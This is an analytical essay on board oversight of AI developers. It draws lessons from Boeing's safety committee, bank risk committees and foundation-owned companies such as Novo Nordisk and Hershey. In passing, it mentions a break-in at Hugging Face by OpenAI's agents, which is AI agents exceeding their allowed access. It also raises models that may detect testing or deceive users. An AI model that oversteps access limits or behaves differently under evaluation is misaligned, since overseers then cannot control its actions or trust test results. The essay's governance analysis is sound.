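Boeing had already appointed other directors with more varied experience. John Richardson, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, joined the board's new Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019 (Boeing, 2019). Stayce Harris, who joined in June 2021, was a 747 pilot with more than 10,000 flight hours at United Airlines (Boeing, 2021). David Joyce, who joined two months later, had run General Electric's aviation division for 12 years. By 2022, Boeing's safety committee had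 a pilot, an engine executive and a nuclear submariner. No AI company, except perhaps OpenAI, has assembled a group as strong in its own field.

### The door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Investigators never found the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts to repair faulty rivets in the supplier's fuselage. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. When the workers closed this one, they did not put the bolts back, record their removal or have anyone inspect the work.

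Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Her two rulings show how much the board's oversight had changed.

| | First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Door-plug failure, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise, who met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
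| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular topic | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety concerns | Had no route to the board | Regular updates on a confidential reporting system |
| First response by directors | An optional call after 25 days | A committee meeting within a day |
| Result of the lawsuit | Main claim proceeded, then settled | Dismissed |

Management had told the directors about most of the weaknesses that contributed to the failure, including inexperienced workers, defective parts from the supplier, repairs to earlier mistakes and poor record-keeping, usually with a plan to improve each one. Zurn held that none of these reports had warned the board of continuing violations of law or of serious harm to the company. The legal test is whether directors acted in bad faith, which is rarely true of a board that keeps discussing a problem. Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised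 the standard as demanding "neither omniscience nor infallibility".

The accident investigators judged the company more harshly because they asked whether it could have prevented the failure. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) calls the faults in how Boeing removed parts "repetitive and systemic". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and its regulator, CBS News reported.

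Findings from a separate expert panel, ordered by Congress after the crashes, help explain why directors might have missed safety problems. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and held over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out seven weeks after the door plug failed. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety. Employees doubted that the confidential reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently pass concerns into the formal safety system.

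That finding changes how to interpret a figure the safety committee received in December 2023, a month before the failure. Employees had made fewer reports through the confidential system than in 2022. The drop could have meant that the factories were getting safer or that workers had stopped trusting the system. Directors could not have determined which explanation was right just by knowing how aircraft work. They would have had to visit the factories or send someone independent to ask.

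The panel also found too little input from pilots in aircraft design, even though a veteran pilot sat on the safety committee. Product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022, although that committee advised the board on safety measures for setting pay. Evidently, little of the directors' expertise had reached the rest of the company. In September 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing's regulator, accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

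The door-plug failure is still weak evidence against expert directors. Boeing had lost many experienced workers in the pandemic, and nobody can count the accidents that the new committee may have prevented. The failure also differed from the 737 MAX design flaw. A few engineers chose that design, and a well-informed director could have questioned it. The door plug's bolts were missing because of one repair among thousands, and no board could check every repair. Expert directors are probably most useful for a few large technical decisions, and they need reliable staff and honest reporting to prevent other failures.

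### Where the law asks for experts

US law has two main rules on expert directors in finance. Section 407 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, only requires a public company to disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 goes further by requiring large banks to have a risk committee with at least one expert. Congress first applied that rule to publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets, and raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

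| | Sarbanes–Oxley, section 407 | Dodd–Frank risk committee rule | Boeing settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Disclose whether the audit committee has an expert, or explain why not | Have at least one expert on the risk committee | Add one expert director and keep at least three |
| Who qualifies | Someone who understands accounting standards and internal controls, through financial work or supervising those who do it | Someone who has identified, assessed and managed risks at a large, complex firm | Someone with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight |
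| Main weakness | A former chief executive can qualify without having been an accountant | Experience of managing risk does not show that someone managed it well | An industry executive can qualify without having worked in safety |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, first proposed a narrower definition of a financial expert, centred on accounting. Companies objected that too few people would qualify, and the final rule included people who had supervised financial staff. The rule also stated that naming a director as the expert does not increase that person's legal liability, because qualified people might otherwise refuse the job.

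DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, tested whether the choice of definition mattered to investors. They studied 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before the Sarbanes–Oxley rules took effect, and measured how each company's share price moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new director was an accounting expert, but showed no reaction when the director had only broader financial experience, such as running a company.

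The gain appeared mainly at companies whose governance was already strong. A skilled accountant may achieve little on a committee that management dominates. The study measures investors' expectations rather than the accuracy of the accounts, but it still gives good reason to define expertise by the work a committee has to do. An AI company that counted any technology executive as a safety expert would repeat the broad definition that investors ignored.

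### Financial experts and risk before the 2008 crisis

Accounting experts check whether a company has followed rules. Bank directors also have to decide how much risk to take, and expertise has a less reassuring record in those decisions. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared US bank holding companies before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, by both accounting and market measures. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

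These directors were probably doing their job for shareholders. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from a risky loan, while depositors' insurers and taxpayers may bear part of the losses. Directors who understood complicated investments could see the potential profit and felt able to approve them. Minton and colleagues considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would agree with them, and found that this did not explain the result. The study could not assign experts to banks at random, so banks with riskier plans may have sought out directors who understood those plans.

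By contrast, *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) found that less financial experience on bank boards was associated with larger losses in the crisis. The study examined the careers of almost 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. State-owned banks, which often had politicians on their boards, did particularly badly.

The two studies may both be right. Directors who know almost nothing about finance cannot tell when a bank is buying investments it does not understand, so some expertise prevents obvious mistakes. Once a board has that basic knowledge, adding more experts may make it more confident without making it more careful, particularly if those experts answer to shareholders who profit from risk.

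### Independent risk departments

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk department was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid staff and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included someone with financial experience.

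Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. The same pattern held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, when higher-scoring banks were also more profitable. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

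These results suggest that experts in a business may favour more risk, while people whose job is to control risk can reduce it if they have enough authority. But a bank scores higher on the index if it has a director with financial experience, so the index does not show that risk departments work without expert directors. Cautious banks may also choose both safer loans and stronger risk officers, in which case a less cautious bank that copied their risk department would reduce its risk by less.

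Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that creating a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because it is meant to help the bank take the amount of risk it intends to. So a committee will make a bank safer only if somebody wants the bank to be safer. This is a point in favour of AI company structures that change whom directors answer to, as Anthropic's trust does, as well as what directors know.

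### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. This danger is well known in large banks, and the Dodd–Frank rule already required Silicon Valley Bank to have a risk expert on its board's risk committee.

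The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of the failure that April. It concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage basic risks. Directors had not received adequate information from management or held managers to account. When the bank's own models showed that rising rates could hurt it, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and it tied executives' pay to short-term profits without accounting for risk. The review also faulted the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors had found many of these weaknesses but had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

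At Silicon Valley Bank, the required expert evidently did not make up for a missing risk officer and poor information. This is only one case, but it fits the studies of the 2008 crisis better than the idea that one qualified director can keep a company safe. It also resembles the case of Boeing, where executives' pay depended little on safety and directors relied on managers' own account of the problem.

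### What carries over to AI

The banking studies suggest that AI companies should distinguish people who know how to build AI from people who know how it fails. A successful AI entrepreneur could fully understand a briefing and still favour an early release, much as the bank experts favoured profitable loans. An evaluation specialist like Paul Christiano is closer to a bank's risk officer, and his role on OpenAI's safety committee is mainly about restraint.

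AI companies have few equivalents of an independent risk department. The largest US banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real authority over releases, but two co-founders with billions of dollars in company stock have held the job. A bank supervisor would probably call that a serious conflict of interest. Anthropic could reduce it by appointing an officer without a large stake and allowing only the board's safety committee to dismiss that person.

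Boeing's two failures also correspond roughly to two kinds of AI risk. Releasing a model is like approving an aircraft's design. It is a large decision that comes up a few times a year, and an expert committee can examine it closely. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was more like the missing bolts, because it grew out of tests that staff were running every day. Directors can reduce that kind of risk mainly by making sure that staff report problems and somebody independent checks the reports.

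AI safety has fewer settled standards than all three fields. An audit committee can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules, so two competent accountants would usually agree on whether the company had counted its revenue correctly. An aerospace engineer knows that a critical system should not depend on one sensor. There is no comparable rule for how much testing is enough to show that a model will not deceive its users. An AI director therefore has to rely more on judgment, which makes expertise more valuable but also harder to define in a rule. Two respected specialists could read the same risk report and disagree about whether to release the model.

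The lack of settled standards also weakens directors' legal duty. Delaware's courts treat a failure to oversee compliance with the law much more seriously than a failure to oversee business risk. In the 2021 Boeing case, Zurn noted that aircraft safety was subject to outside regulation as well as essential to the business. If an AI developer ignored only its own safety policy, its directors could argue that they had taken a business risk, and would probably have a good chance of winning. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* suggests that the 2026 ruling has made such claims against directors harder still. A law that required developers to follow their published safety frameworks would remove much of the business-risk defence, because ignoring a framework would then be illegal.

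## Companies owned by foundations and trusts: Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Patagonia

Boeing and the banks recruited expert directors, who still answered to ordinary investors. A foundation or trust chooses the directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, the chocolate maker Hershey and the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation that owns Novo Nordisk and the trust that owns Hershey are about a century old, so there is a long record of how they use their power. They have used it mostly in decisions about money and jobs, and there is very little evidence on whether such owners make products safer.

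### How each owner holds control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, set up in 1924, funds medical research and other causes. Through an investment company, Novo Holdings, it owns more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025), because its unlisted A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy.

Hershey has a similar arrangement. Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphan boys in 1909, and in 1918 he gave nearly everything he owned, including his shares in the company, to the trust that funds the school. Hershey's Class B shares have ten votes each and its common shares have one. The school's trustee controls nearly all of the Class B stock, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*. Class B makes up about 27% of the shares and 79% of the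 votes, based on the share counts in The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026).

Patagonia separates votes from profits almost completely. In 2022, founder Yvon Chouinard's family put all of the voting stock, 2% of the total, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to a nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, which receives whatever profit the company does not reinvest. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022) put that profit at roughly $100 million a year. The trust approves board appointments and charter changes (Fortune, 2022).

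On paper, Patagonia's structure is the closest of the three to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). But the Chouinard family elects and oversees the trust's leaders, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*, and also sits on the company's board. A commentary in Fortune (2022) argued that the family had given away the profits and kept control, which seems right. Patagonia shows that a company can give up its profits for a cause, but not whether a trust would restrain a founder, because the founder's family runs the trust.

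### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk's share price began falling in mid-2024 as the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The foundation asked the company's board for more seats and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would step down. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company for 16 years, joined the board as an observer, and the foundation planned to nominate him as a full director in March 2026, as it explained in *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.

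Novo Nordisk's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of its members, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On October 21, the company announced that the two sides could not agree (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Because the foundation held most of the votes, the board called a special shareholder meeting, and seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, said they would leave. At the meeting 24 days later, shareholders elected Sørensen chair, along with three new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

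The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the company's board in under a month. It had several advantages over OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed to remove its chief executive in 2023. The foundation named its candidates and explained its aims on the day the dispute became public, and it backed the new chief executive, so staff had no leader to defend. Other investors also shared its wish for the company to grow faster. A foundation that replaced directors in order to delay a profitable product would probably meet much more resistance.

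The change also left the board with less scientific knowledge, at least for a few months. The foundation had nominated Mikael Dolsten, formerly Pfizer's chief scientist, but he dropped out before the meeting. The foundation proposed no one in his place and left the new board to find further candidates for March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Kasim Kutay, a former investment banker who runs Novo Holdings, became chair of the research and development committee. Deccan Herald noted that Britt Meelby Jensen, another new director, was not independent because she sat on the board of Novo Holdings. Counting Sørensen, at least three of the five directors elected by shareholders therefore had ties to the foundation.

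Majken Schultz, who chairs the Danish foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said she would never do what Sørensen did (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). The dispute confirmed her view that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She thinks a company should understand any "red lines" its foundation has.

Sørensen now chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, although he gave up a third post as chair of Novo Holdings. If he makes a serious mistake at the company, the foundation's directors will have to overrule their own chair. OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Schultz's approach would suit an AI trust better. Trustees could tell a company in advance which safety failures would lead them to replace directors, and then stay out of management.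 They would need to know enough about AI to decide which failures should be on that list.

### The Hershey sale that Pennsylvania stopped

In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to give up control of the company but could not. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, so a few years of poor chocolate sales could have hurt the school it funds. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) reconstructed what happened next almost day by day in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*.

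News of a possible sale broke on July 25, and Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents and workers feared that a buyer would close factories. Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale and went to court, where his main witness, a former Hershey chief executive, predicted job losses. On September 4 a judge temporarily blocked any sale. Legal experts expected the trustees to win their appeal, and the chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share. But by then the trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On September 17, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The shares fell to $65 the next day.

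Ten of the 17 trustees soon left, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale. Four people from central Pennsylvania replaced them.

After allowing for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff found that the news of July 25 had raised Hershey's share price by 25.5%. From this they calculated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, give or take $300 million. The trust's own share of the loss was about $850 million, or $62,000 for each Hershey employee. To check that the rise wasn't just an ordinary swing in the price, they ran the same test on 600 randomly chosen days and almost never found a jump as large.

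The sale clearly mattered a lot to investors, but the estimate of $2.7 billion is probably too high. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% rise to the company's value after its shares had jumped. Applying it to the value on the day before gives about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's share would be about $700 million. The estimate also leaves out what workers and the town gained from keeping the company. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that some of the rise may have reflected hopes that a buyer would overpay.

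They concluded that the trustees had been poor owners, because good ones would already have used their votes to make the company more valuable. That reasoning works for a trust that exists to fund a school, but it could mislead if applied to an AI company. Suppose Anthropic's shares rose 25% on news that its trust was about to dissolve. The rise alone would not show whether investors believed the trustees had tolerated bad management or had been holding back profitable but dangerous models.

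The case also shows how an attorney general can divert a charity from its purpose. The trust existed to educate children, and Fisher's office conceded in court that its investments were "imprudently" concentrated, but he fought to keep them concentrated to protect local jobs. Klick and Sitkoff argue that attorneys general usually neglect charities because supervising them wins few votes, and that when they intervene, they may serve their own political interests. Fisher ran advertisements claiming that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election. Hershey still announced plant closures and a new factory in Mexico in 2007.

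Pennsylvania also changed its law in November 2002. Trustees of a charitable trust who want to sell a controlling stake that came from the trust's founder must now notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, and like Fisher, they are politicians who have local jobs to think about. In less than eight weeks, Fisher helped defeat a trust that held 77% of the votes, which suggests that they could be very effective. His example also suggests that they are most likely to act when many voters are angry, which may not be when a model is most dangerous.

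### What research on foundation ownership has measured

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study statistically. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with tens of thousands of other Danish companies.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
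| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Founders usually donate companies that have already succeeded |
| Companies that closed or merged into another | 1.5% | 2.8% | No clear difference from family-owned companies |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | After adjustments, the gap with family-owned companies is 6 percentage points |
| Senior managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | Foundation-owned companies have more managers; after adjusting for this, fewer leave |
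| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | The difference is very small |

Part of the difference in survival comes from when foundations acquire companies. A founder might typically donate a company about 30 years after starting it, so businesses that fail young never count as foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached age 30. By age 60, about 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared, against 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The gap is still large, though less dramatic than the claim in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) that foundation-owned companies live five times longer.

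Foundation-owned companies also borrow less, which helps them survive a bad year. Their owners seem patient with managers only while the business makes money. After a year of losses, their managers were no more likely to keep their jobs than managers at other companies, and more likely to leave than those at family-owned ones. The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted sooner, while the company was still very profitable.

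Thomsen and colleagues used profitability only to make their comparisons fairer, and did not test whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable. They cited earlier studies, several by Thomsen, as evidence that foundation-owned companies can compete successfully.

Founders who give their companies to a foundation give up the chance to sell them or leave them to their children. Such people may have run their companies cautiously from the start. Thomsen and colleagues think founders very likely choose foundation ownership because it suits the company they have already built. If so, foundation ownership is partly a result of long-term thinking as well as a cause of it. Similarly, any long-term thinking at Anthropic may be partly a cause of its trust, not only a result of it.

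In *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine foundations of the kind they study, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the research. The study relies on company accounts and official registers, which funders could not easily influence, but an independent team should still repeat it.

### Patience is not the same as safety

None of these results concerns harm to customers or the public. The index of long-term behaviour combines figures on research, investment, wages, job cuts, cash and debt, so a company could score well while selling dangerous products. No large study appears to compare recalls, accidents or legal violations at foundation-owned companies with those at other companies. Thomsen, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, argues that foundation ownership can improve a company's sustainability if it is well governed. That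 is a broader claim about environmental and social goals, and a company can cut its carbon emissions without making its products safer.

Foundation-owned companies can have serious safety and compliance failures. In 2017 Novo Nordisk agreed to pay about $58 million to settle US allegations that its sales staff had played down a possible cancer risk from Victoza, a diabetes drug. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch, an engineering company mostly owned by a charitable foundation, €90 million for failing to properly supervise the supply of engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. Companies with ordinary shareholders have had similar scandals, so these two examples cannot show which kind of owner does better.

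Patience might not lead to safety, because a patient owner can still ignore harm that the company won't have to pay for. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, *d*. A cost of *C* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *C*/(1 + *d*)^*t*, so a higher rate makes distant costs look smaller. Suppose a product would earn $500 million now and do $2 billion of harm to strangers, and a court would make the company pay $300 million of that in 15 years. An impatient owner with a discount rate of 10% would count the payment as about $72 million, and a patient owner with a rate of 2% would count it as about $223 million. Both would sell the product, because neither counts the other $1.7 billion of harm.

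An owner's patience does help when the harm would eventually destroy the company. A typical Danish industrial foundation's most important aim is to keep its business alive, so it would have good reason to avoid a catastrophic accident. But the same aim may lead an owner to rush a product out if it fears that competitors are pulling ahead.

The interests an owner has to protect therefore matter more than how far ahead it looks. OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, and Anthropic's trust is supposed to consider the public, so both owners have a reason to count the $1.7 billion. Novo Nordisk and Hershey provide no evidence on whether an owner with such a purpose would accept a large loss to protect strangers.

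### How AI trusts differ from older owners

| Owner | Set up | Economic stake | Control | Who can hold it to its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 1924 | More than 25% of shares | More than 70% of votes | The Danish Business Authority, a regulator |
| Hershey's school trust | 1909 | About 27% of shares | About 79% of votes | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2022 | 2% of shares | All votes | The founder's family, which elects its leaders |
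| OpenAI Foundation | 2015, as OpenAI's original nonprofit | Roughly a quarter of shares | Appoints the directors | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's LTBT | 2023 | None | Elects four of seven directors | Mostly insiders and large shareholders |

An economic stake gives an owner a reason to pay attention. The Novo Nordisk Foundation noticed the company's problems partly because the falling share price was shrinking its own wealth. Anthropic's trustees get no such warning, and Klick and Sitkoff would expect people with nothing to gain to be weak overseers. But a falling share price is mostly a sign of lost profits. A dangerous model that sold well would probably raise the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake until something went wrong, so neither the foundation nor Anthropic's trustees could rely on the market to reveal a safety problem.

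The Novo Nordisk Foundation also has more help than Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee, who work part-time. Its holding company, Novo Holdings, has its own board, whose new chair spent decades in the industry (Novo Holdings, 2025).

The largest difference between these companies and AI companies may be the need for outside money. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies that can pay for most of their own growth, because selling shares weakens the foundation's control and borrowing puts the company at risk. Patagonia can ignore investors because it does not need them. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on investors and suppliers, who can ask for weaker safety rules in return for their support, even without votes. So the long survival of Danish foundations is a poor guide to how long an AI trust will keep its influence.

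Overseers of AI companies also have less time to act. About 17 months passed between the start of Novo Nordisk's decline and the election of its new board. That is reasonably quick for a drug company, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Trustees who waited for poor results before acting would often be judging models that the company had already replaced.

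When the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted, its chair had run the company for 16 years and could take over the board himself. AI developers are too young to have produced many former insiders like him. Most people with that much experience of building advanced models still work for a developer or own shares in one.

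## The arguments for and against requiring safety experts

No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI developer to put a safety expert on its board. Anthropic's trustees have elected four directors, none of them a safety expert, and OpenAI's safety committee has specialists only because the nonprofit's directors chose to appoint them. A requirement could reserve a board seat for someone who has tested advanced models. Its value would depend on what that person noticed that other directors missed, and on whether the board could act on it.

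### Evidence prepared by people who want to launch

Executives decide which tests to run on a model, their staff run them, and the same company writes up the results. Most of these people want to release the model, because they have worked on it for months and many own stock. This can affect the evidence even if everyone is honest, because a team that hopes for a good result will usually look harder for mistakes after a bad result than after a good one.

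In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) acknowledged that although Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete. A director with no technical background can check that a report covers every subject the company promised, but will find it much harder to notice that a test has stopped measuring anything useful.

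In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. The company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A much more capable model can then score about the same as its predecessor, and someone who read only the scores might conclude that the risk had barely changed. Anthropic disclosed the problem, so its directors could read about it, but they still had to judge whether the rest of the evidence was good enough, which takes some knowledge of what good evidence looks like.

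Directors can also see evidence that outside experts cannot. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic shared some of this evidence with METR, but an outside evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show. The board can ask for all of it, though this access is largely wasted if no independent director can interpret internal test data.

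An expert could also question decisions that management presents as cautious. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI systems help build better ones. But Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). He said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. His reasoning is reasonable but does not explain why two weeks is long enough. A director who had tested models could ask which tests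 the staff would finish in 14 days and which they would have to skip.

### How an expert could change a decision

An example with invented numbers shows how much this kind of knowledge could matter. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious flaw, and the company's tests catch 80% of flaws and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be flawed. The tests would catch 40 of them and miss the other 10, so 960 models would pass, including the 950 sound ones. A model that passed would therefore have a 10 in 960 chance of being flawed, or about 1%.

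Suppose the board has decided to accept a risk of up to 2%. Management reports that the model passed and puts the remaining risk at 1%, so the board approves the release. But an expert director reads the details and sees that testers gave the model only one attempt at each task, and that the model could probably tell it was being tested. The expert estimates that the tests catch only 40% of flaws, which means 30 flawed models would pass along with the 950 sound ones, and the risk would be about 3%. The test result hasn't changed, but the board should now delay the release because the estimated risk is above its limit.

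The expert's estimate can be rough. If *p* is the share of models with a flaw and *c* is the share of flaws that the tests catch, the risk that a model that passes has a flaw is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). With *p* at 5%, this risk stays under 2% as long as the tests catch more than about 61% of flaws, so the expert only needs to judge whether the tests catch more or less than that.

The result depends heavily on how common flaws are.

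| Share of models with a serious flaw | Risk after a pass if tests catch 80% | Risk after a pass if tests catch 40% | Right decision with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | Release in both cases |
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.1% | Depends on how good the tests are |
| 20% | 4.8% | 13.0% | Delay in both cases |

In this example, the expert's discovery changes the decision only if between about 3% and 9% of models are flawed. Nobody knows the real percentage for any kind of severe risk, and directors might sensibly set a much lower limit for a flaw that could kill thousands of people. With a limit of 0.1%, the discovery would change the decision if between about 0.2% and 0.5% of models were flawed. So an expert will often make no difference to a release decision, even when the expert is right about the tests.

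An expert also makes no difference if the board cannot stop the release. Suppose a company develops 100 models, and three flawed ones pass its tests. Better tests would have caught two of them. An expert who notices the weak tests half the time, and persuades the board to insist on better ones in 60% of those cases, would prevent 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 flawed releases on average. A board with the same authority but no expert might notice the weakness only 10% of the time, and would prevent 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the chief executive can release models without the board's approval, both figures fall to zero.

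Anthropic's board normally receives a risk report only after executives have made their decision about a release. An expert director there could criticise the tests and improve the next round, but could rarely change that release. The same person would have more effect as a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release.

### Objections about the experts themselves

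In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), all partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, set out several objections to appointing a dedicated AI expert. They point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to serve on a public company's board, and that many of these people have investments or business ties in the industry. AI developers may find it even harder than other companies to recruit a suitable expert, because the best candidates often work for a rival or for the government. Both of the early AI specialists on Anthropic's trust left because of conflicts with their other work.

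AI companies also keep hiring independent experts. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists 18 writers and advisers for *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law. By the time the report came out, one had joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

But the other 16 had not, and requiring two experts at each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take only 18 people. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 leading experts on AI safety and governance, about half of whom worked outside AI companies. Some of that half were policy specialists who had never tested a model, and others would not want the job. Even so, the shortage looks like a reason to phase in a requirement, not to reject it. A company could manage the remaining conflicts of interest by barring the expert from owning stock in any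 AI developer and from voting on matters that involve a former employer.

Gesser and colleagues add that an expert takes a seat that could have gone to someone who understands another risk, and that very few companies depend on AI heavily enough to need an expert director. They were writing for companies in general, and an AI developer is clearly one of those few.

Another concern is that other directors might defer to the expert and stop asking questions or learning about AI. This could well happen, but directors on a board without an expert also defer to someone, usually the chief executive. One expert gives them a second opinion. Two would be better, because the other directors could hear them disagree. The chair could also take the other directors' questions before the experts give their views.

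The objection that specialists may share the company's assumptions is harder to answer. AI safety is a small field, and many of its leading researchers have worked for the companies they would oversee. They may also agree with those companies about strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful developer can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practices, and can do so more effectively if it is in the lead, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A director who believed this would have the same reason as management to approve a release that kept Anthropic in the lead. Before the 2008 crisis, banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, perhaps partly because those experts thought like the bankers they oversaw.

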